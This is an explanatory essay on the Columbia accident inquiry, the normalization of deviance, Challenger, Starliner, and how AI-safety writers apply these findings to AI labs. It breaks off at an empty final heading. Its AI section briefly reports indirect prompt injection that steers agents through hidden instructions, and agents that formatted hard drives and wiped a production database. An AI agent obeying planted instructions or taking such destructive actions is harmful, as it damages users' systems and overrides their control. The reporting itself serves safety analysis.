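# The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's findings on NASA's culture, and what they can teach AI labs

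## The accident and what the Board found

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on 1 February 2003 while returning from sixteen days in orbit, killing all seven astronauts. NASA had already lost one shuttle, *Challenger*, in 1986. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (the Board) investigated the second loss for nearly seven months and reported on 26 August 2003. It traced the accident to a piece of insulating foam that had hit the wing during launch. It gave equal weight to how NASA ran the shuttle programme, including how managers had come to regard foam as harmless and why worried engineers could not get a photograph of the wing. Writers on artificial intelligence now apply those findings to the companies that build the most capable AI models.

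A shuttle on the launch pad consisted mainly of the winged orbiter that carried the crew, a large external tank of liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and two solid rocket boosters. Foam on the tank prevented the build-up of ice, which could break off and damage the orbiter. *Columbia* lifted off on 16 January 2003 on mission STS-107, the 113th shuttle flight despite its number. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a chunk of foam came off the left "bipod ramp", a cover shaped by hand over one of the fittings that joined the tank and orbiter, 81.7 seconds after launch. A fraction of a second later it hit the front edge of the left wing and breached the panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite, that protected it. During re-entry, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure until the wing failed,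 sixteen minutes before the planned landing. Shuttle managers had thought that foam could not seriously damage such panels, but when engineers fired a block of foam at one in a test for the Board, it made a hole.

### How the Board worked

NASA set up the Board within two hours of losing contact with the orbiter, under a procedure it had adopted after *Challenger*. Hal Gehman, a retired Navy admiral, led it (PBS, 2003). The twelve other members included Rear Admiral Turcotte, who spent much of the inquiry with the shuttle's rank-and-file workers. More than 120 staff and about 400 NASA engineers supported the Board. Investigators examined over 30,000 documents and held over 200 formal interviews, while more than 25,000 people searched the ground for debris.

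The Board had an unusually full record of e-mails, console logs and meeting transcripts from the flight, and it published much of it. Its wider review of NASA's safety practice is harder for outsiders to check because it relied partly on frank statements that employees made off the record.

The Board's members decided early on to look for causes beyond the foam, because they believed that "complex systems almost always fail in complex ways". They criticized the typical investigation, which finds the part that broke and the person closest to it, and leaves everyone believing that a repair and retraining have solved the problem. Members of Congress had also suggested a broad examination of human spaceflight, and the Board acknowledged that these conversations had influenced it.

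### Two decades of falling foam

The shuttle's designers had treated debris as a serious danger. Their specification barred the tank from shedding debris from its critical zone and required the orbiter's heat shield to withstand only trivial impacts, below 0.006 foot-pounds. *Columbia*'s first flight, in 1981, met neither condition, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles, but it kept flying the shuttle. The Board later found foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had imagery (82 per cent). The left bipod ramp, the source of some of the largest pieces, had lost foam on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, about one in ten.

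NASA had a procedure for such events. Once managers declared an "In-Flight Anomaly", a named office had to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. NASA handled the seven known losses from the left ramp as follows.

| Mission | Launch | Foam missing (inches) | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-7 | June 1983 | 19 × 12 | Declared an anomaly; closed it after repairing the orbiter |
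| STS-32R | January 1990 | Divot up to 28 across, reaching into the ramp | Declared an anomaly; closed it after drilling vent holes in the foam |
| STS-50 | June 1992 | 26 × 10 | Declared two anomalies; closed them on conflicting grounds |
| STS-52 | October 1992 | 8 × 4 | Missed it until the Board asked for a review |
| STS-62 | March 1994 | 1 × 3 | Missed it until the Board asked for a review |
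| STS-112 | October 2002 | 4 × 5 × 12 | Declared no anomaly; assigned an "action" |
| STS-107 | January 2003 | About 20 × 10 × 6 | Declared an anomaly after the loss |

The 1983 paperwork covers the damaged tiles but not why the foam came off. In 1992 one office closed its file by calling the damage an "accepted" risk, NASA's term for a known threat that the programme would tolerate. The office responsible for the tank closed its file on the same event by deciding that there was no safety issue. Over the years the distinction between the two labels blurred, and NASA came to treat foam strikes as a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights.

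NASA had already had one very close call. In December 1988, debris from a booster left 707 marks on the orbiter *Atlantis* and knocked off a tile. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie underneath, and the mission's commander later told the Board that without it the heat might have burned through. As soon as Mission Control learned of the strike, it asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm, so NASA had a precedent for inspecting debris damage in orbit.

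STS-112 matters most because it flew three months before *Columbia*'s last launch. The lost piece of foam hit a booster and left a gouge about four inches wide. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, but a panel under the shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, declined. It was the first time the programme had withheld that label from a known loss of bipod foam. The panel told the tank office to find the cause, then let the due date slip until after two more missions, the second of which was STS-107.

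At the readiness review for the first of those missions, STS-113, the tank office claimed in its slides that foam loss had never been a "Safety of Flight" issue and that the ramp's design had not changed. The second claim was false. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that no foam would come off the same area. It reached that figure by leaving out three earlier losses, ignoring the flights without pictures, and averaging in the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to fail. The Board called the calculation a sleight of hand and put the chance of foam loss ten times higher. The reviewers did insist on replacing "not a safety-of-flight issue" with "accepted risk", and then signed. Linda Ham, who attended that review and later chaired the team managing *Columbia*'s flight, reread the argument five days after launch and wrote to Dittemore that the "rationale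 was lousy then and still is".

### The decisions during the flight

Photo analysts spotted the strike on 17 January, the second day of the mission. They had never seen so large a piece hit so late in the ascent, and no camera showed the point of impact clearly. One camera that might have helped was out of focus because of an improperly maintained lens. The analysts' chair asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida, to obtain pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could take. By that afternoon, before any analysis had begun, other managers had agreed that the strike posed no safety problem and that work on it could wait until after the holiday weekend.

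Boeing engineers worked through the weekend anyway, as part of what became the Debris Assessment Team. To estimate the damage they used Crater, an equation that predicts how deep a projectile will penetrate a heat-shield tile:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V₀)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × τ^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, L and d are the length and diameter of the piece of foam, and ρ is its density. V is the perpendicular part of its velocity, V₀ is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating, and S and τ are the tile's strength and density. 0.0195 is an empirical constant. The equation is a curve fitted to experiments, so it is reliable only near the conditions of those experiments. Boeing and NASA had checked it against pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, fired at single tiles. The piece that hit *Columbia* measured about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the largest test piece, though the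 team believed at the time that the ratio was 640. The diameter used in the equation was six inches, but the equation had been validated only up to two. The analyst had used the program only twice before, and he did not consult the more experienced group in California, which had handled such work until that month.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed bare aluminium to re-entry. The team set the result aside because the equation had overestimated damage in the small-scale tests and did not account for the tile's denser lower layer. Both points were correct, but nobody had shown that they would hold for a piece of this size.

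The analysis of the wing's leading edge, the part that had broken, was even less thorough. A similar equation, calibrated with ice in 1984, predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and the only modelled trajectory that hit the leading edge did so at 21 degrees. Foam is less dense than ice, so the engineers judged that the panel would hold. In both analyses, the engineers used their judgement to override an alarming result from the model.

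The team knew how uncertain all this was, and every member wanted pictures. The Board counted three requests, one from the photo analysts on 17 January and two more on 21 January. The last came from Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair from NASA, who warned an engineering manager that without better images the answers might range from acceptable to "horrible". He asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He sent this through his engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, and managers mistook an operational need for an engineer's wish.

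On the morning of 22 January Hale telephoned a Defense Department representative, and military planners began looking for a suitable camera. When Ham heard of this, she asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and all said no. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and she later said publicly that she had not known it wanted images. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. The Board presented its reconstruction of those 90 minutes as likely rather than certain, but someone's notes record the reasons given at the time, which were that nothing could be done even if the pictures showed something and that the programme did not want to spend the resources. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could see.

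The engineers heard that they would need to show a "mandatory need" for pictures. When investigators later asked what that phrase meant, most of the team shrugged. The team had to show that the damage was bad before anyone would order pictures, but it needed the pictures to show how bad the damage was. The Board found that managers required engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule in dangerous work is that someone must prove that it is safe. Rocha drafted an e-mail that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

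On 24 January the team presented its results at 7 a.m. to a room so full that people lined the hallway. An hour later a manager summarized the results for Ham's team from memory, without charts, and no one asked a technical question. Ham wanted to confirm that the damage would only require repairs after landing. The official minutes do not mention the subject.

The Debris Assessment Team concluded that its analysis showed no safety-of-flight issue, and Rocha endorsed that conclusion in writing on 26 January. The managers therefore did not simply overrule engineers who knew of the danger. The managers also knew in principle that foam was a hazard. When Ham asked on 22 January whether foam was too light ever to endanger the orbiter, a senior colleague answered "NO" and named the leading-edge panels among the critical areas. The engineers were refused a way to narrow their uncertainty, and they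 then endorsed a conclusion that their evidence could not support.

### The findings about the organization

The Board defined organizational culture as the "values, norms, beliefs, and practices that govern how an institution functions". Its central judgment was that NASA's "organizational culture and structure" had "as much to do with this accident as the External Tank foam". The Board still considered the foam a cause, and it named structure (who reports to whom, who pays for what) alongside culture. In its synopsis, the Board put the point more strongly, calling management practices "as much a cause" of the accident as the foam.

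Some of the pressure came from NASA's commitment to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and missing the date would have put further support from the White House and Congress at risk. To meet it, NASA had to fly ten shuttle missions in under sixteen months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day. Senior officials denied that there was undue pressure, but the workforce described a great deal of it, and the Board judged that the evidence favoured the workforce's account.

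The deadline affected *Columbia*'s flight even though the shuttle was not bound for the station. Delaying STS-113 would have kept a station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit and pushed back Node 2, which gave managers a reason to treat the October foam loss lightly. Most of Ham's questions during STS-107 were about what the strike might mean for the next launch. Schedule pressure is seldom documented, though, and in its formal finding the Board concluded only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions.

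Budgets had been shrinking for years. NASA had cut its workforce, handed much of the shuttle's operation to a contractor in 1996, and dropped more than half of its mandatory inspection points. In its report's *History As Cause* chapter, the Board told the White House and Congress to recognize their own part in the accident.

The evidence on the safety office is firmer because it comes from organization charts and funding rules. Shuttle managers paid for safety staff out of the programme's own budget, so the people who checked the programme depended on it for their jobs. One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston held safety posts for both the centre and the programme and also represented headquarters, so he was responsible for independently assessing his own work. Government auditors recommended central funding in 1990, but NASA did not adopt it. During the flight, safety representatives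 attended the meetings but stayed largely silent. NASA's most senior safety official deferred to the shuttle's managers when a colleague raised the question of images. The Board proposed, among other remedies, a technical authority with its own funding.

Information was also lost as it moved up the hierarchy. A forty-minute briefing at one level became a three-minute item at the next. The Debris Assessment Team's slides put the most important fact, that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the test data, at the bottom of a page with "conservatism" in its title. Ham's team met five times in sixteen days, although the rules required daily meetings. Two engineers who feared a landing on flat tyres at first ruled out simulator runs because the mission's managers had not formally requested any. They then arranged some after hours, because astronauts were training in the simulator,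 but their worries never reached the people running the mission. Members of the Debris Assessment Team told investigators that anyone who raised contrary views about safety risked ridicule.

NASA's habit of treating past success as proof of safety underlay all this. Each safe landing seemed to confirm that foam was harmless, and the slides for STS-113 cited 112 flights without serious damage as a reason to fly again. An independent team had warned NASA in 1999 that the programme was using earlier successes to justify greater risk. The Board called this pattern the normalization of deviance, a term it borrowed from the sociologist Diane Vaughan.

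These findings did not portray people at NASA as careless. In Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, Gehman said that a report on everything NASA does well would have been thicker than the one he was holding.

### Whether the crew could have survived

Ham had assumed that nothing could be done for a damaged orbiter, and the Board asked NASA to check. NASA's study supposed that managers had sought images at once and that astronauts sent outside on the fifth day had found the hole. It rated a makeshift repair with scraps of metal and a bag of frozen water as high risk. A rescue by *Atlantis* looked better. *Columbia*'s crew could have stretched its supplies until 15 February, a limit set by carbon dioxide in the cabin air. Ground crews working around the clock could have had *Atlantis* ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. The Board judged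 the plan "challenging but feasible", provided that managers had known for certain before the seventh day of the flight that the damage was potentially catastrophic.

That condition is strict, because only the first of the three requests, made on 17 January, fits the study's timetable comfortably. The request that NASA cancelled reached the military's planners on the morning of the seventh day.

E-mails, logs and interviews let investigators establish who knew what, and when. Managers knew the size of the foam within days, engineers asked for pictures, and Ham stopped the effort to get them. These records can't show whether the crew would have survived under a different culture. A better culture would very probably have led to a photograph or a spacewalk, but bringing the crew home would also have required a clear view of the hole, a faultless countdown, and a second launch with the same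 unrepaired foam on the tank.

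## Normalization of deviance: the sociology behind the findings

Vaughan developed the idea of the normalization of deviance in a study of the first shuttle accident. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. In its booster rockets, rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments against hot gas. After an unusually cold night for Florida, the rings in one joint failed to seal, and a flame escaped and breached the external tank. The Rogers Commission, appointed by the president to investigate, found that NASA had known for years that hot gas was eroding the rings, and that engineers had advised against launching in the cold.

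Vaughan spent much of the following decade working out why NASA launched anyway. She read the engineering documents and interview transcripts that the official inquiries had left in the National Archives, and she interviewed participants herself. She used these to reconstruct each decision in order, based on what people knew at the time. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake made by people who were following NASA's rules, though she had expected to find managers breaking safety rules under pressure.

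### How a warning becomes normal

Normalization of deviance, as Vaughan describes it, begins when a part behaves in a way its design does not allow. On the shuttle's second flight, hot gas eroded an O-ring, which the designers had not expected. Engineers examined the damage, calculated that the joint could tolerate more, and judged it safe to fly again. The shuttle returned safely, which seemed to confirm the calculation. Engineers then treated further erosion within the margin as predicted behavior. When a flight produced worse erosion, they repeated the analysis and widened the margin. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this growing body of accepted experience to an elastic waistband.

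"Deviance" here means departure from the design, or from what an outsider would tolerate. The people involved thought they were conforming. *System Effects*, Vaughan's later essay on both accidents, explains why the evidence did not alarm them. Some of it was mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by flights with little or none, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Some was weak, because the worst cases arose in conditions that nobody expected to recur. Eventually O-ring erosion became so common that it looked routine.

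A launch in January 1985 shows how this worked. The shuttle had stood on the pad through three nights of record cold, and afterwards engineers found that gas had passed the first O-ring in a joint and reached the backup. They realized they needed data on how cold affected the rings. But the backup was undamaged and such weather seemed unlikely to return, so they put off the work and still had no test data a year later, on the eve of *Challenger*'s launch.

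Safe flights were also weaker evidence of low risk than they seemed. Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, put the realistic risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per launch. At that risk, all 24 flights before *Challenger* would succeed about 79 per cent of the time (0.99^24), and all 87 flights between the two accidents about 42 per cent of the time (0.99^87). Neither run could do much to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from the 1 in 100,000 that some NASA managers believed in.

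Vaughan added two conditions that kept the process going, one of which was production pressure. NASA depended on Congress for annual funding and had promised frequent flights, so it had little time for problems the shuttle seemed to survive. It stopped flying for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but would not stop to study an ambiguous one at length.

The other condition was structural secrecy. Everyone at NASA knew that O-rings eroded and that foam fell off, but the senior managers and safety staff who might have intervened relied on the project engineers' analysis. Before each launch, NASA held a four-level Flight Readiness Review, designed to be adversarial and open to all. The engineers' judgment that the damage was acceptable lost detail at each level, and the reviewers ratified it. Because they had followed every procedure, people felt surer that the shuttle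 was safe.

### Mistake or gamble

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared flying with known O-ring damage to playing Russian roulette. The Board rejected the comparison because a player knows that the next shot may kill. NASA was already working on fixes for the O-rings in 1986 and for the foam in 2003, but without urgency, because it officially considered neither problem a danger to a crew. One manager described the earlier problem as "just eroding rubber O-rings".

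This answer is convincing for the years of gradual acceptance. The night before *Challenger*'s launch is harder to explain this way, because engineers warned managers directly. Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C). Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed this by telephone from 8.45 to 11.15 p.m. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, attacked the analysis and asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers then conferred privately. A senior vice president told them to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Only the managers voted, and the company withdrew its objection. When a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke.

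Vaughan argues that the participants had no procedure for such a meeting, so they fell back on the habits of the Flight Readiness Review, where engineers had to support their arguments with numbers. Thiokol's engineers had only a qualitative argument. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he could not quantify his concern but knew that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Mulloy was repeating the reasons that Thiokol itself had given for earlier flights. It was normal at NASA to demand data, but now the people who wanted to stop the launch had to prove that it was unsafe. Seventeen years later, the engineers who wanted photographs of *Columbia*'s wing faced the same burden of proof.

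The record of that night shows that managers wanted a particular answer and had the authority to get it, but it does not show that they believed they were risking lives.

### *Challenger* beside *Columbia*

Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on both inquiries, said during the second that she heard "echoes" of *Challenger*. The Board developed the comparison in chapter 8 of its report, "History As Cause". It argued that engineers had normalized foam loss much as they had normalized O-ring erosion, and that decisions by the White House, Congress and NASA's leaders had created the conditions for both.

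| | O-ring erosion (*Challenger*) | Foam loss (*Columbia*) |
|---|---|---|
| First acceptance | After the second flight | Before the first flight, as part of expected tile repairs |
| Lower official status | Joint reclassified as having a backup; problem closed a month before launch | "Action" in place of an In-Flight Anomaly |
| Late warning | January 1985: gas reached the backup ring | October 2002: foam damaged a booster |
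| Earlier written concern | A trail of worried memos | None that the Board could find |
| Last decision | Before launch: 34 people, one evening | After launch: staff across NASA, sixteen days |
| Safety staff | Nobody thought to call them | Attended, listened and concurred |

The missing memos suggest that NASA had normalized foam strikes even more thoroughly than O-ring erosion. Designers expected some tile damage from the start and budgeted for repairs, so foam damage became part of an existing maintenance problem.

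The final decisions also went wrong in different ways. In 1986 a small group followed a formal procedure too closely. In 2003 the engineers had to follow the chain of command, while the managers met irregularly and relied on one influential colleague's opinion instead of analysis. A theory that explains both rigid procedure and its absence may identify a deeper cause than either, but it is also harder to prove wrong.

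Vaughan took part in the inquiry, which limits how far the Board's agreement confirms her theory. She testified to the Board and then joined its staff as a researcher and writer. *NASA Cultures* (2006) collects papers by Vaughan, the historian Alexander Brown and the political scientist Todd La Porte. Its editors noted that Vaughan largely wrote chapter 8 and that the Board gave social causes equal weight with technical ones partly at her urging. Anyone can check the e-mails and foam records, which she did not produce, but the interpretation came largely from Vaughan, whose theory it supported.

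### Objections to the theory

Vaughan and the Board each studied a case that ended in disaster. Every organization that runs complicated machines accepts some anomalies, and most of these presumably never hurt anyone. Two disasters are not enough to establish how often accepting anomalies leads to an accident, or whether safer organizations accept fewer. Vaughan reduced hindsight bias by following decisions in the order they were made, but this does not correct for choosing a case that ended in disaster. Her material also shows that NASA grounded the shuttle for defects that plainly threatened it, which supports her view that people normalize ambiguous dangers more readily than obvious ones. But Vaughan acknowledged that researchers know much less about organizations that began to normalize dangers and then reversed course. Studying those organizations would test her theory better than studying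 another disaster.

Research in other industries has the same weakness. In a 2023 systematic review, Sedlar and colleagues examined 33 studies that applied the idea to high-risk work. The evidence is qualitative, so it can show that researchers recognize the pattern in many workplaces and which conditions accompany it, such as production pressure, but it can't be used to calculate a rate of accidents. A researcher who looks for normalized deviance after an accident will also almost always find some.

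The vagueness of "culture" is a further difficulty. La Porte, in *NASA Cultures*, called it a "slippery concept" and used it only for lack of a better one. An investigator can easily infer a bad culture from an accident and then use that culture to explain the accident. The vagueness also caused practical problems. NASA's leaders, most of them engineers, told Vaughan that changing culture seemed "fuzzy". In December 2003 the agency invited bids to analyse and repair its culture. It gave contractors three weeks over Christmas to reply, and later added ten days. The winning firm ran a survey that 40 per cent of staff answered, then concentrated on training managers to listen and engineers to speak up. Vaughan objected that this left schedules, structure and the distribution of power unchanged. Her theory is easier to defend where it concerns those things, because an outsider can check who pays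 the safety staff and who may refuse a launch.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex systems, thought power explained *Challenger* better than culture did. Thiokol's managers could outvote their engineers, and the company depended on NASA for business. Vaughan does not deny this, and she criticized the Rogers Commission for overlooking managers' power over engineers. The disagreement matters most for the remedy, because if power was decisive, training managers to listen will achieve little unless someone outside their control can stop a launch.

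A rival account traces the accidents back to Apollo. Jones, an engineer at NASA, reported that an early calculation predicted the loss of thirty astronauts before three returned safely from the Moon. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers would hurt public support, and the agency stopped calculating them. It then designed the shuttle without formally estimating the risk, and placed a fragile orbiter beside the fuel tank with no way for the crew to escape. One contractor's study found that solid-fuel boosters failed about once in 40 flights, but its sponsor at NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. On this account, the design made accidents likely, and the investigators blamed the last people who could have prevented them.

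Jones is right that the design made the shuttle dangerous, and the Board also listed the original compromises among the causes. But a dangerous design does not explain why managers cancelled the request for photographs. Better risk analysis did not protect *Columbia* either, because an organization can normalize a danger even when it quantifies the risk. NASA restored such analysis after *Challenger*, but its safety office still produced the misleading 99 per cent estimate for foam in 2002.

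Brown's *NASA Cultures* offers an explanation from engineering practice. For *Columbia*'s tiles, Boeing used Crater, an equation that a Rockwell engineer devised in 1966 for Apollo spacecraft. Working it by hand was slow but kept users aware of its assumptions. By 2003 it was a spreadsheet that gave precise-looking answers and hid the limits of the original tests. This helps explain why an inexperienced analyst could misuse the tool, but not why NASA refused requests for images, which would have made the tool less important.

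The last dispute is about the standard the Board used to judge NASA. In chapter 7 of its report, the Board compared NASA with organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents. La Porte and his colleagues had studied such "high-reliability organizations" on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at nuclear power plants. They found that these organizations rewarded staff for reporting errors, even their own, and let the most skilled people take charge when work became urgent. Outside watchers, such as regulators, kept pressure on the organizations. La Porte warned against generalizing from these few cases, which were not a systematic sample.

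Carriers and control towers also repeat similar operations many thousands of times, while the shuttle had flown 113 missions. The Board insisted that the shuttle was experimental, which makes mature operations a doubtful benchmark for its accident rate. They are a fairer guide to how an organization should behave, because it can reward people who report errors and ask the engineers in the room what they think without having flown thousands of missions.

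### The reforms as a test

If the theory is right, changing NASA's structure should change how it handles the next warning. The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and waivers, get its funding from headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. It wanted the headquarters safety office to have direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff, with its own resources. It also asked for a flight schedule that matched NASA's resources. It made no formal recommendations to the White House or Congress.

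In 1986, seventeen years before the *Columbia* accident, the Rogers Commission had asked for a realistic flight rate and a safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office but left each space centre with its own safety organization, still dependent on programme funds. It raised safety staffing, then cut it again as budgets fell. NASA never fully set up an independent safety office, so the *Columbia* accident cannot show that such an office fails.

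The second attempt also began badly. NASA heard that the Board would recommend a new safety body and started building one before the report appeared. This body, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, could re-examine anomalies that engineers had declared harmless, which is a sensible answer to normalization. But the Board had wanted a technical authority, so NASA had to start a separate organization. Many insiders resisted, partly because the new structure conflicted with their ideas about who should be accountable. Vaughan recalled two administrators asking her why NASA could not simply replace the engineers who had backed down before each accident.

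Shuttle flights resumed with STS-114 on 26 July 2005. NASA had removed the bipod ramps, but about two minutes after launch a piece of foam weighing roughly a pound broke from a different ramp on the tank and missed the orbiter. NASA had considered that ramp before the flight and misjudged the foam again, deciding that the ramp was safe to keep. Astronauts inspected the heat shield in orbit, and NASA, which no longer treated a safe return as a reason to carry on, stopped further launches for almost a year.

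The shuttle flew 22 missions after *Columbia*, the last in 2011, without losing another crew. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 80 per cent. Those flights are poor evidence that the reforms worked, for the same reason that earlier safe flights were poor evidence that foam was harmless.

Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station, is a later test. It took its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, into orbit on 5 June 2024. Several thrusters failed on the approach to the station, and the capsule temporarily lost some ability to manoeuvre. NASA kept it in orbit for 93 days, brought it back empty, and returned the astronauts on a SpaceX craft in March 2025. On 19 February 2026 NASA released an investigation of the flight and classified it as a "Type A mishap", its most serious category,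 although nobody was hurt.

Much of the report on Starliner resembles the findings on *Columbia*. Thrusters had also failed on an earlier flight without a crew. According to Aerospace America, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that investigations of the capsule's earlier faults often ended with a fix or an accepted "unexplained anomaly" before anyone had found the cause. Production pressure came from NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry crews, which the agency admitted had influenced engineering decisions. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes a passage saying that programme leaders seemed to have decided to bring the crew home in the capsule before hearing every view. The investigators described "organizational silence", and one person they interviewed compared dissent to "pushing a rock uphill".

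This time, however, the astronauts did not return in the doubtful capsule. The people who felt ignored included NASA's technical authorities, whose role descends from the Board's recommendation. Leaders above the programme then intervened to get more analysis before the final decision, which is roughly what the Board had wanted for *Columbia*. But NASA also had months to run tests, a space station where the crew could wait and another company's spacecraft to bring them home, so the reforms alone do not explain the outcome.

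The resemblance to *Columbia* also deserves somewhat less weight because NASA had asked the investigators to look for cultural causes, and they worked in an agency that had known the Board's conclusions for two decades. Their interviews are still good evidence that people felt unable to object, 21 years after the Board reported the same thing. The technical cause of the thruster failures was still unknown when the report came out. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reported in September that no astronauts would fly on Starliner until 2028 because of further safety redesigns.

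## How writers on AI use the shuttle findings

Writers on AI safety usually argue from *Challenger* and seldom from *Columbia*. They argue that NASA's engineers were skilled and wanted to fly safely, but the way NASA worked led them into disaster, and that frontier AI labs (the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models) work in similar ways. How much this analogy proves depends on which features of NASA the labs share.

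### Early versions of the argument

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues open the chapter on organizational risks in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) with the *Challenger* disaster. They discuss it alongside Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory that killed at least 66 people. They argue that such accidents happen even without rivals or malicious actors, and that the problem is worse for AI because its builders understand it less well than engineers understand reactors and rockets. In one example, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of a training reward, and the model learned overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. They recommend the habits of high-reliability organizations, such as studying near misses and rewarding people who report mistakes, but don't expect these to be enough for AI.

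The chapter is less reliable on *Challenger*, which it presents as a disaster without competitive pressure. Hendrycks's later textbook attributes the disaster to "organizational negligence, not competition" in a review question in its *organizational risks* chapter. The shuttle was competing with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites, and Vaughan described the pressure on NASA to fly often. She also found people working hard at their procedures, which most readers would not call negligence.

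Raymond Arnold's March 2023 essay, *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, draws on the same research into high-reliability organizations that the Board used to judge NASA, though it never mentions the shuttle. Arnold had heard AI researchers propose using weak AI to learn how to control stronger AI, raising the capability in steps, and stopping if the next step looks too dangerous. He doubts that the labs have worked out how to stop. He says the signs of danger will be subtle and inconvenient. A pause leaves managers with idle staff who fear for their jobs, and researchers who disagree with it can take their knowledge to a competitor. He therefore wants everyone with power in a lab, including senior engineers, to treat being ready to stop as one of their main duties.

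His evidence is thin. He cites a hospital group in Iowa that reported far fewer serious safety events after eight years of effort, but says he isn't sure he believes such figures. His account of corner-cutting in biology labs comes from a conversation with one former worker. The obstacles he lists are still useful because they explain how a lab could sincerely promise to pause and then fail to do it.

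### Trust in unreliable agents

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to AI agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. Agents are AI systems that act for a user by running commands or sending messages. They make mistakes, and an attacker can steer them by hiding instructions in a web page or document they read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Rehberger says software should treat a model's output as untrusted and check it before acting on it. Companies skip the check, nothing bad happens, and they skip it again because "it worked last time". He points to agents that have formatted hard drives and wiped a production database, and to vendors who sell agents while warning that the agents might compromise the customer's computer.

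The comparison works well in one respect, because Rehberger can name the rule that companies are departing from. But he describes what vendors do now, whereas Vaughan followed one organization's decisions over the years. Some vendors may have knowingly accepted the danger from the start, which would be a gamble rather than normalization of deviance.

### The fullest version

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the theory to frontier labs as a whole and believe they are the first to do so at length. They take four mechanisms from research on organizational failure and illustrate them with three disasters: *Challenger*, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, in which software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of faulty sensor data.

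| Mechanism | Earlier disaster | Match in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | *Challenger*: a launch schedule that had already slipped | Competition between labs, and between the United States and China, makes safety tests look like delay |
| False assurance from prior success | *Challenger*: flights with eroded O-rings came back safely | Good test scores and releases without visible harm count as proof of safety |
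| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island: operators handled small faults informally and could not tell what the reactor was doing | Safety teams, product teams and leaders work apart, so findings may not affect a release |
| Eroded independent oversight | 737 MAX: Boeing employees did much of the regulator's certification work | Labs write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks, the policies that say which capabilities trigger which safeguards |

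The evidence for these matches is uneven. On production pressure, the paper asserts that people who urge caution at AI labs now carry the burden of proof, as they did at NASA. It cites four works for this claim, but three were published between 2014 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed. Those three may explain why a lab would reverse the burden of proof, but they can't document how today's labs decide on a release.

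The point about false assurance is stronger, and may apply to AI even more than to the shuttle. NASA flew much the same vehicle each time, but each new AI model differs from the last, so its predecessor's clean record is weaker evidence about it. Heavy use gives a lab good evidence about common faults, but little about harms that require an ability earlier models lacked.

As an example of structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who left their labs and complained publicly that products came first. One was Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's "Superalignment" team, set up to find ways to control very advanced AI. According to Dean Ball's May 2024 newsletter essay *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, Leike said he left because he disagreed with senior management. Managers must have heard a warning to disagree with it, so his case suggests a difference in power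 more than a failure to get information to them.

The comparison with Boeing holds where labs enforce their own rules. But "erosion" is an odd word for oversight that the paper calls embryonic, since AI had no strong regulator to weaken. The paper also claims that mechanisms which appeared separately in the earlier disasters now appear together, but its own account of *Challenger* contains two of them, and Vaughan found structural secrecy there too.

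### Remedies, limits and a proposed test

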